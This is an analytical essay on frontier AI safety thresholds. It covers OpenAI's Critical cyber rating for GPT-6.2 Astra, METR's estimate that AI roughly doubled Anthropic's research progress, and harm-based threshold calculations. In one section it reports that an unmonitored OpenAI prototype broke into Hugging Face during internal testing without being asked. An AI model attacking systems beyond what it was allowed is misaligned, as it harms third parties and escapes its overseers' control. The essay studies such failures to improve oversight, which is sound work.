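The speed of the change is less open to doubt. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier and much easier simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's chief executive said he had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the best models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took little more than a third as long as its predecessor.

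### How late the rating came

OpenAI rated Astra Critical 25 days after announcing that it couldn't rule this out. The model was probably past the threshold for all of that time, since the later tests confirmed the earlier suspicion. We don't know when it first crossed, because testing can only show that the crossing happened between one test and the next. The delay probably did little harm, because OpenAI had tightened its controls on 7 August, before it was certain.

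The July prototype is more troubling. OpenAI disclosed the break-in during the week of 20 July, so the weekend Johnston described was no later than 18–19 July. If the prototype was Critical, it had passed the threshold at least 19 days before OpenAI first announced that any model might have, and at least 44 days before the first Critical rating. It must also have had the ability for some time before using it. During that period it lacked the protection that a Critical rating would have required. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

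OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, it had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to a model it never planned to release.

The High threshold gave some warning, since about six months passed between the first High rating and the first suspicion that a model had reached Critical. But OpenAI had no alert threshold in the upper part of the range between High and Critical, so the ratings did not distinguish GPT-5.3-Codex in February from a model close to Critical in July.

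### Would a number have worked better?

A score would have been easier to check than "hardened" or "novel", and would have made it harder for OpenAI to leave the July question unanswered. But OpenAI's tests show that choosing the score would have been difficult.

One problem is that the tests become less informative over time. OpenAI has retired both benchmarks it used to assess High because models now pass nearly everything in them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory instead. A threshold based on this benchmark could have classed a model as Critical because it had memorized the flaws.

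Irregular's challenges involve real systems and are harder to memorise. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% of them and Astra solved 38%. Any Critical threshold between those figures would have produced OpenAI's ratings, but a threshold of 50% would have left Astra at High. The sampling error for Astra is only about 6 percentage points, so the difficulty is knowing where danger begins. One way to choose the threshold is to work back from expected harm, but this requires estimates that nobody yet has with much confidence.

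The difficulty levels don't help much either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's results rose slightly with difficulty, from 14% to 17%. If models do better on hard challenges than on medium ones, "can solve hard challenges" is not reliably a higher threshold than "can solve medium challenges".

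A numerical threshold would have helped in July only if OpenAI had already tested the prototype. A break-in may be better evidence of danger than any benchmark, but it doesn't produce a score. A definition in words can cover such evidence, but only if someone is required to apply it. OpenAI could have set a score that automatically triggered a review, and also committed to treating any model that breaks into a real company as Critical until OpenAI could show otherwise. Under that commitment, the stronger safeguards would already have been in place during the argument over "all severity levels".

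## Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of AI progress

Anthropic can reach its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research when AI progress runs at twice its previous rate. OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds include no such number. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the previous rate, with an error range extending well above and below two.

### From one job to a rate of progress

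A model reached Anthropic's older threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. No benchmark measures that directly, so Anthropic asked a small group of its staff. It used their answers in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it assessed how much catastrophic risk its models posed.

METR reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can affect the conclusion in such a small survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took later changes to the report into account, no longer objected to the presentation.

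METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed.

METR also objected that the argument didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This turned out to be important, because by the autumn of 2026 METR thought progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, although AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

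Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, covers both full automation and acceleration. Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities overall, and research automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

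The second case further requires the new rate to be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

The first case also has a test. Zvi Mowshowitz reports from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a measure of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, but its successor, Mythos 5, scored 50.3%. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what score would mean a model could replace all the researchers. Most of the argument in 2026 was about the second case.

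### Why doubled productivity is not enough

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

If G is the normal yearly gain and r is the rate of progress relative to normal, then

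yearly gain = G^r.

If computing power still grows only threefold a year, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27 instead of the usual 3. Since 27 is 3³, methods have to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast.

Researchers have to speed up by even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement in methods rises only with the square root of how fast researchers work, so they would have to work nine times as fast to triple that rate. Cotra estimates that the speedup needed is about four to nine times at the start of an acceleration, rising to perhaps ten after several months because the easiest ideas have already been found.

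In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would make methods improve only √2, or 1.41, times as fast. The yearly gain from methods would rise from a factor of 3 to 3^1.41 = 4.7, and the total gain from 9 to about 14. That corresponds to an r of 1.21, about a fifth of the way from normal progress to the threshold.

Anthropic's staff think they have sped up far more than that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this fits surprisingly well with the estimate of ten.

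The match is weaker support than it looks because it depends on the assumption that researchers' work accounts for half of progress in methods. A tripling would require researchers to work only 4.8 times as fast if that share were 70%, but 39 times as fast if it were 30%. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and they are too loose to determine whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

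### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The Next Web reports that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated, so they no longer registered gains in capability.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

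That is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because a doubling of AI progress is a sign that other dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than the safeguards against them, and isn't itself a catastrophe. The threshold therefore has some safety buffer, although nobody has measured how large it is.

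Anthropic could still defend its conclusion under the policy's wording. The threshold is crossed only if the company observes or expects a doubling, and considering one plausible is not the same as expecting it. But an estimate of 1.97 would have counted as a crossing under the 2024 version of the policy, which required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

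METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR relied on Anthropic's records for the unreleased models and did not test them itself.

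For its main estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. It included unreleased models, which it could date by when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

The scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

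Tests such as METR's time horizons measure growth in capability better than its level, which is one advantage of a threshold on the rate of progress. But Anthropic's threshold requires estimating the ratio of two growth rates, each with its own error, and METR had only about a year of data for the second rate.

Small differences in scores therefore matter. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of LessWrong comments, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. Raising the ratio from 1.9 to 2 would then take only about 1.5 more points over a year. Mowshowitz gives the same figure for the gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2.

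The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR changed that assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Time horizons have a similar weakness, since nobody knows whether equal steps on the scale are equal steps in capability.

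METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. It is unclear how far this carries over to open-ended work.

### Which old rate, and how much of the speed-up is AI

The ratio also depends on what counts as the old rate. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

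The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment came out. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI doing the research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025.

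If so, Anthropic's slow period before late 2025 was a poor baseline. The policy partly guards against this by comparing the new rate with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. But the fastest rate "we've observed" could mean either Anthropic's own fastest rate or the industry's. The second reading would raise the threshold, because the baseline would include OpenAI's faster progress.

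METR agreed that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, although it called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

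If METR is right about the 80%, the threshold's condition on the cause is easy to meet, since the policy requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. nostalgebraist's explanation makes a lower share more credible, but the condition would fail only if that explanation accounted for nearly all of the acceleration.

The acceleration may also have been partly a one-off jump. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the data matched quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone as the explanation, but not against this combination. A jump by itself would not lead to further acceleration, and 1.63 is clearly below the threshold.

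Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could bring forward the danger that the threshold is meant to warn of. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, particularly for the 80% figure, because the benchmark scores alone don't show what caused the acceleration.

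Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

### The chance that progress had already doubled

METR's published interval allows a rough calculation of how likely it was that Anthropic's progress had already doubled. If the error follows a bell curve on a log scale, its standard deviation is

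σ = ln(2.8 / 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.16.

The interval is not quite symmetrical around 1.9, even on a log scale, where its midpoint is √(1.5 × 2.8) = 2.05. The estimated chance that the true ratio is above 2 therefore depends on whether the middle of the distribution is 1.9 or 2.05. Estimating that chance also requires treating the confidence interval as a range in which the true ratio probably lies, which assumes that nothing else is known about the ratio.

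| Middle of the distribution | σ | Chance that the true ratio is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9, METR's main estimate | 0.16 | 37% |
| 2.05, midpoint of the interval | 0.16 | 56% |
| 1.9, with a wider error | 0.25 | 42% |
| 1.4, including all developers | 0.16 | 1% |

The third row treats METR's looser range of 1.3 to 3 as a 90% range. The fourth assumes that the estimate for all developers has the same error as the main one. Switching from the first row to the second moves the answer from one side of 50% to the other, even though both use the same published interval. The choice of models makes a much bigger difference, and σ doesn't account for it. In the same way, the choice of which years to use affected mackerel catch limits more than the accepted level of risk did.

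Anthropic's policy has no buffer below two. A buffer of the kind ICES uses for fish stocks would trigger action at the estimate where the chance of having passed the threshold reaches 5%:

2 × exp(−1.645 × 0.16) = 1.54.

The private August figure of 1.97 was already well above that, as were some estimates in Anthropic's system cards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, and about 1.7 in one for a Haiku model. Adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. All these figures are below two, but a policy with such a buffer would have required Anthropic to act by August.

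A lower trigger causes more false alarms. If the estimate were exactly 1.54, there would be a 95% chance that progress had not yet doubled. If σ were 0.25, the trigger would fall to 1.32, and a fairly modest acceleration would set it off.

Whether that is too cautious depends on what Anthropic must do at the threshold. It plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development activity and use AI to analyse the logs, systematically test its models' alignment, improve its own attempts to break its safeguards, and publish the results, subject to outside review. Most of these measures would be useful even if progress had not doubled, and several take a long time to prepare. Starting them too early would burden the company far less than halting development would, so a trigger near 1.5 seems reasonable.

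### Meeting the threshold on expectation

In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed it.

METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't establish that by itself. The case is stronger because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to have measured a doubling; expecting one also counts. If Anthropic thinks progress is already close to twice the old rate, AI is the main cause, and nothing obvious will stop further acceleration, it is hard to see how it could not expect a doubling. Anyone who prefers the estimate of 1.4, or thinks reasoning training explains most of the change, can reasonably disagree.

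Letting Anthropic act when it expects a doubling is sensible because a rate of progress can only be measured after a delay. By the time METR could estimate that progress had nearly doubled over a year, Anthropic had already made about eleven months more progress than it would have at the old rate. A rule that required a clear measurement would have taken effect only after that extra progress.

The weakness of the "expect" part of the threshold is that expectations can be wrong in either direction. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. If Anthropic had relied on forecasts like those at the start of the year, this part of the threshold would have given no warning.

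Outsiders also can't easily check what a company expects, particularly when it redacts its forecasts. Anthropic's incentives also differ between documents. A company can get into legal trouble for leaving a serious risk out of a share prospectus, so it has reason to mention a threshold it might soon meet. In a Risk Report, saying that it has met the threshold brings new expectations about safeguards. These incentives may help explain why Anthropic's wording changed from "not yet by a factor of 2" in August to "may imminently meet" in November, although the evidence also grew between the two.

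Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current, so the company had not rewritten the threshold in response to the new evidence. Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite a threshold when crossing it seems harmless to them.

### Whether the threshold caused the pause

In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company had also postponed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January 2027. Amodei said the company would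 wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

These measures affect the risk addressed by the threshold differently. Pausing releases keeps new models from the public, but Anthropic's researchers can still use them to build better ones. Delaying pretraining slows the research itself.

The threshold does not appear to have formally required the pause. Anthropic's policy does not list a pause among the measures for this threshold, so Anthropic could have met it and kept training and releasing models without breaking the policy, as long as it took the listed measures. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that "we undertook it proactively". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also treats the pause as voluntary.

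The timing still suggests that the two had a common cause. The announcement came less than four weeks after METR's assessment, and Amodei's main concern was AI that helps build its successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community. The company's shares rose on the news, which is weak but welcome evidence that a developer can slow down alone without investors punishing it.

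Amodei also proposed a "speed limit", under which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Unlike the threshold, this rule doesn't require measuring the rate of progress. Its effect would also grow as progress sped up. If each model took eight weeks to help produce its successor, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle to ten weeks and slow progress by a fifth. With a four-week cycle, the same wait would slow progress by a third.

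## Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Neither OpenAI's definition of Critical nor Anthropic's doubling of AI progress specifies how much harm the company would accept. The alternative is to decide how much harm is acceptable first, then work back to the capability that would cause it. Koessler and colleagues recommended this approach in 2024, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* carried it out only in part in July 2026.

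### Why risk estimates should inform the threshold but not dictate it

According to Koessler and colleagues, companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that is. This can make a capability threshold too strict when other obstacles make the harm unlikely. It can also put the thresholds for two dangers at very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. A company would see the difference if it measured both in expected deaths or dollars. Fixing the tolerable level of risk beforehand also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide it is acceptable.

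They still don't think risk estimates alone should determine the threshold. Capability tests are uncertain, but risk estimates are much more so because they add guesses about attackers, victims and defences. A company might estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk, yet reasonably keep it because it distrusts the estimate or because the capability has large benefits.

This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it lets a company disregard any estimate it dislikes. Koessler and colleagues suggest a middle course. If a model exceeded a risk threshold, the company would have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the model wouldn't be automatically blocked.

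### The cyber calculation

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts from expected harm. For each kind of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the damage from a success. AI can raise any of the three. The paper adds up the extra harm from all kinds of attack and multiplies it by an exposure factor, s, which depends on how the developer releases the model. For a model that the public can use through the developer's online service, s is 1.

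The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this among ten kinds of attack and then estimates what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add. In the latest test the paper cites, Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in an earlier test. The paper uses that 60% as the success rate for attacks on large firms.

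| Kind of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
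| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four rarer kinds, such as attacks on infrastructure | 3,272 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

For phishing, 20% of 80 million is 16 million extra attempts. At a 12% success rate, 1.92 million of them succeed, and at $10,000 each they cost $19.2 billion.

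The paper compares the total with $1 billion, a figure it takes from California's Senate Bill 53. The highest exposure that keeps added harm within that benchmark is

s = 1 / 67.9 = 1.5%.

A developer would therefore have to cut exposure to 1.5% of what public access would allow.

Everything in the table scales with the $500 billion, so moving that one input within its stated range moves the answer by the same factor:

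| Cost of cybercrime without AI | Added harm with public access | Highest acceptable exposure |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |

Safeguards that prevented 95% of the added harm would be good enough in the first case, but in the last case the remaining harm would be nearly seven times the acceptable level.

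The table counts only extra attacks, but existing attackers could also use the model. If those behind the six common kinds of attack reached the success rates in the table, the added harm would be about $164 billion and the highest acceptable exposure would be 0.6%. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If defenders cancelled all the added phishing, malware, email fraud and small-firm ransomware, about $18 billion of added harm would remain.

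The finding that public access exceeds $1 billion holds under many changes, at least within this model, but the percentage does not. The paper presents its figures as illustrative, and the split among the ten kinds of attack is its own guess, adjusted to total $500 billion.

### How the form of release changes the answer

The same model causes very different amounts of harm in the calculation depending on who can use it:

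| Form of release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights, which anyone can download and modify | $135.8 billion |
| Public online access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

The exposure factors behind these figures rest only on the paper's own judgement. Vetted access passes the $1 billion test, but it would fail if vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as assumed. Companies can misjudge their own controls. For example, Anthropic's contractors used its models for eleven months without biology classifiers.

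The figure for internal use is the least convincing because it covers dishonest staff, break-ins and stolen models, but not a model that attacks someone without being asked. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is dated 20 July 2026, the same week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done this to Hugging Face during an internal test.

### From exposure back to capability

The calculation gives a limit on access, but a capability threshold needs a limit on what the model can do. If p is the share of attempts in which a model completes the simulated network, the figures in the table give

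added harm = 49.9 + 30p (in billions of dollars).

Even a model that never completes the network adds $49.9 billion in expected harm, about fifty times the benchmark, so no score on this test is low enough for public release. Taken literally, the calculation would have ruled out releasing Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten of its attempts.

One could leave out the common crimes, which barely depend on the skills that the network tests, and apply the $1 billion only to attacks on large firms and infrastructure. Then 0.25 + 30p = 1, and the capability threshold is a success rate of 2.5%. This threshold also depends heavily on the estimated cost of cybercrime:

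| Cost of cybercrime without AI | Capability threshold (success rate) | Straight failures needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 16% | 18 |
| $500 billion | 2.5% | 119 |
| $1 trillion | 0.8% | 358 |

The threshold varies by a factor of 19. The last column uses 95% confidence, and the usual ten attempts are too few even in the easiest case.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes that a developer strengthen safeguards once a model completes the simulated network at all, with fixed software and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The main reason is that no model before 2026 had done so, and the paper states that this reasoning would stand even if the dollar figures changed. That makes the threshold more robust, but expected harm then explains why the threshold matters without determining where it lies.

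The paper counts the threshold as crossed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. This rule is meant to keep a single lucky run from deciding the result, but it adds no protection, because one success always lifts the lower end above zero. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. The rule is also likely to miss a capability that a model does have, since a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

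A shared threshold would still have helped in April 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5, which completed the network in two of ten attempts, as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. The proposed rule would have covered both models. It no longer separates the leading models, since both Astra models have completed a much harder network. However, the paper also sketches higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened targets.

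### Why the biology calculation stalls

For biology, the paper uses the same formula, with deaths in place of dollars, but puts no numbers into it. Unlike cybercrime, sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times for anyone to measure a success rate. Experts can judge how likely an imagined novice would be to complete each step, but they have no outcomes to check their judgement against.

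The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. If novices already plan correctly half the time, perfect planning advice alone can at most double their overall chance. The practical stages are less of a barrier than they seem if attackers can choose among several routes. For example, if three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%.

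Most tests measure knowledge that matters in the early stages. The paper found no test that covers the whole chain, is still hard for current models and is backed by several companies. Uplift trials come closest, but they aren't standardised and outsiders can't repeat them.

It therefore describes only what a threshold might look like. Simulations based on expert estimates would have to show that a model multiplies the chance of a successful attack by more than an agreed ratio, such as two, and that most of the gain comes in the practical stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates across companies. Leaving the threshold blank was right, because a number would have implied knowledge that doesn't exist.

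### A different rule for AI research

Faster AI research could make many dangers worse without leading to any particular one, so the paper doesn't estimate the resulting harm. Instead, it looks for a rule that fits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already accepted.

Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate of progress, which the paper treats as lasting a year. OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for "several months", which the paper reads as three. Both give one extra year of progress:

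(2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months, and (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months.

The paper adopts OpenAI's version and measures progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's score rose by 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, well short of five times.

The two thresholds are equivalent only at those values. A company that ran at four times the normal rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress without triggering the proposed rule. The choice also follows from the paper's aim of finding a minimum that every company has in effect accepted. That is a reasonable basis for an agreement, but it gives little evidence of where the danger begins.

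### What published policies state

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On the group of criteria for whether a company states a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. The other nine scored below 10%.

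None of the twelve combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't say what probability of it would be acceptable. Without a probability, those numbers can't guide a decision, because almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster.

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes this kind of risk management and helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its policy. They chose a demanding standard, and deciding whether a policy scores 10% or 25% on a criterion takes judgement. They also scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its 2026 rewrite. But the most important finding depends little on the scoring, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

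They also found that Google DeepMind's framework had become less specific. Version 2.0 gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantially faster AI progress, and version 3.0 dropped the example.

Some policies set numerical limits on test results rather than on harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists xAI's limit for biology and chemistry, which requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This limit is easy to check, but the number of deaths it would prevent depends on which questions the model answers and who asks them.

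Many developers look only at marginal risk, the risk their model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers use different baselines. If the baseline includes competitors' models, five companies with equally dangerous models could each report adding almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

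*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is a harsher critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They reviewed five policies dated up to March 2025. None stated how much residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) the company would accept, or how it planned to estimate that risk.

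Collman and colleagues also object that the policies list foreseeable dangers and guard against each one, although the total risk includes dangers nobody has thought of. They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, its balance between false alarms and missed dangers, and the residual risk it accepts. They predict that honest figures would make further scaling look reckless.

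One can doubt that prediction and still support the demand, because a company that thinks the risk is tiny should find it easy to say so in numbers. Anthropic has since partly met the demand with its August 2026 estimate of the risk from novel biological weapons, but that estimate doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

### Objections to putting a number on it

The estimates may be too unreliable to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that nobody can check risk models the usual way, by comparing predictions with outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Small changes in the inputs can also change the result greatly.

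Most of the risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. Under that assumption, an attack with four steps that each succeed half the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding overall. But an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others, and if all four steps succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%.

Jackson and colleagues defend risk models by pointing out that two models can disagree about the total risk and still agree on which safeguard helps most. In the cyber calculation, for example, vetted access comes out far safer than public access at every baseline. This is a good reason to use risk models for choosing safeguards, but a weaker reason to use them for setting thresholds, which depend on the total. Jackson and colleagues add that a model covering only some scenarios may underestimate the whole risk, whereas setting a threshold requires an upper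 bound.

A company could also produce artificially low estimates. If an estimate multiplies five probabilities and an analyst lowers each one by a fifth, the result falls by two-thirds, although no single input looks unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor so that nobody can manipulate the total, though this would help less if the company chose all the assessors. They also suggest having regulators check the estimates or make their own.

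In the debate over planetary boundaries, critics have objected that a numerical limit presents a political choice as a technical one. The same objection applies to the $1 billion in the cyber calculation. California's law uses that amount for damage from a single incident, but the calculation compares it with a yearly total, nearly three-quarters of which comes from common, mostly small crimes. California's legislators never decided that an extra $1 billion a year in such crime would be intolerable, or that it would outweigh the benefits of a public model.

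Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this choice whenever they release a model, without saying so. A published figure at least gives people something to dispute. They consider regulators the most legitimate body to set it, and note that regulators in other industries have consulted the public first. That answers the objection only if a regulator actually sets the figure, because a company that picks its own makes the choice visible without gaining any more authority to make it.

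### How nuclear and aviation regulators set their numbers

American aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight-hours. Nobody could confirm that rate just by watching aircraft fly, because reaching 95% confidence would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure. Nuclear engineers had the same problem and dealt with it by splitting an accident into smaller failures, estimating the chance of each, and combining the estimates. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to a 1975 American reactor study. The method works when engineers can list the ways a system fails, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI model.

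Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their numerical targets from other industries or countries. American nuclear regulators compared their plants with coal, the main competing source of electricity. Few regulators weighed costs and benefits systematically. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The figures that AI regulators could borrow therefore differ by as much as a factor of 100,000.

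British nuclear regulation offers a more useful model because it sets two limits. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find that test vague, but the middle band is wide enough that a tenfold error in the estimate can't turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one.

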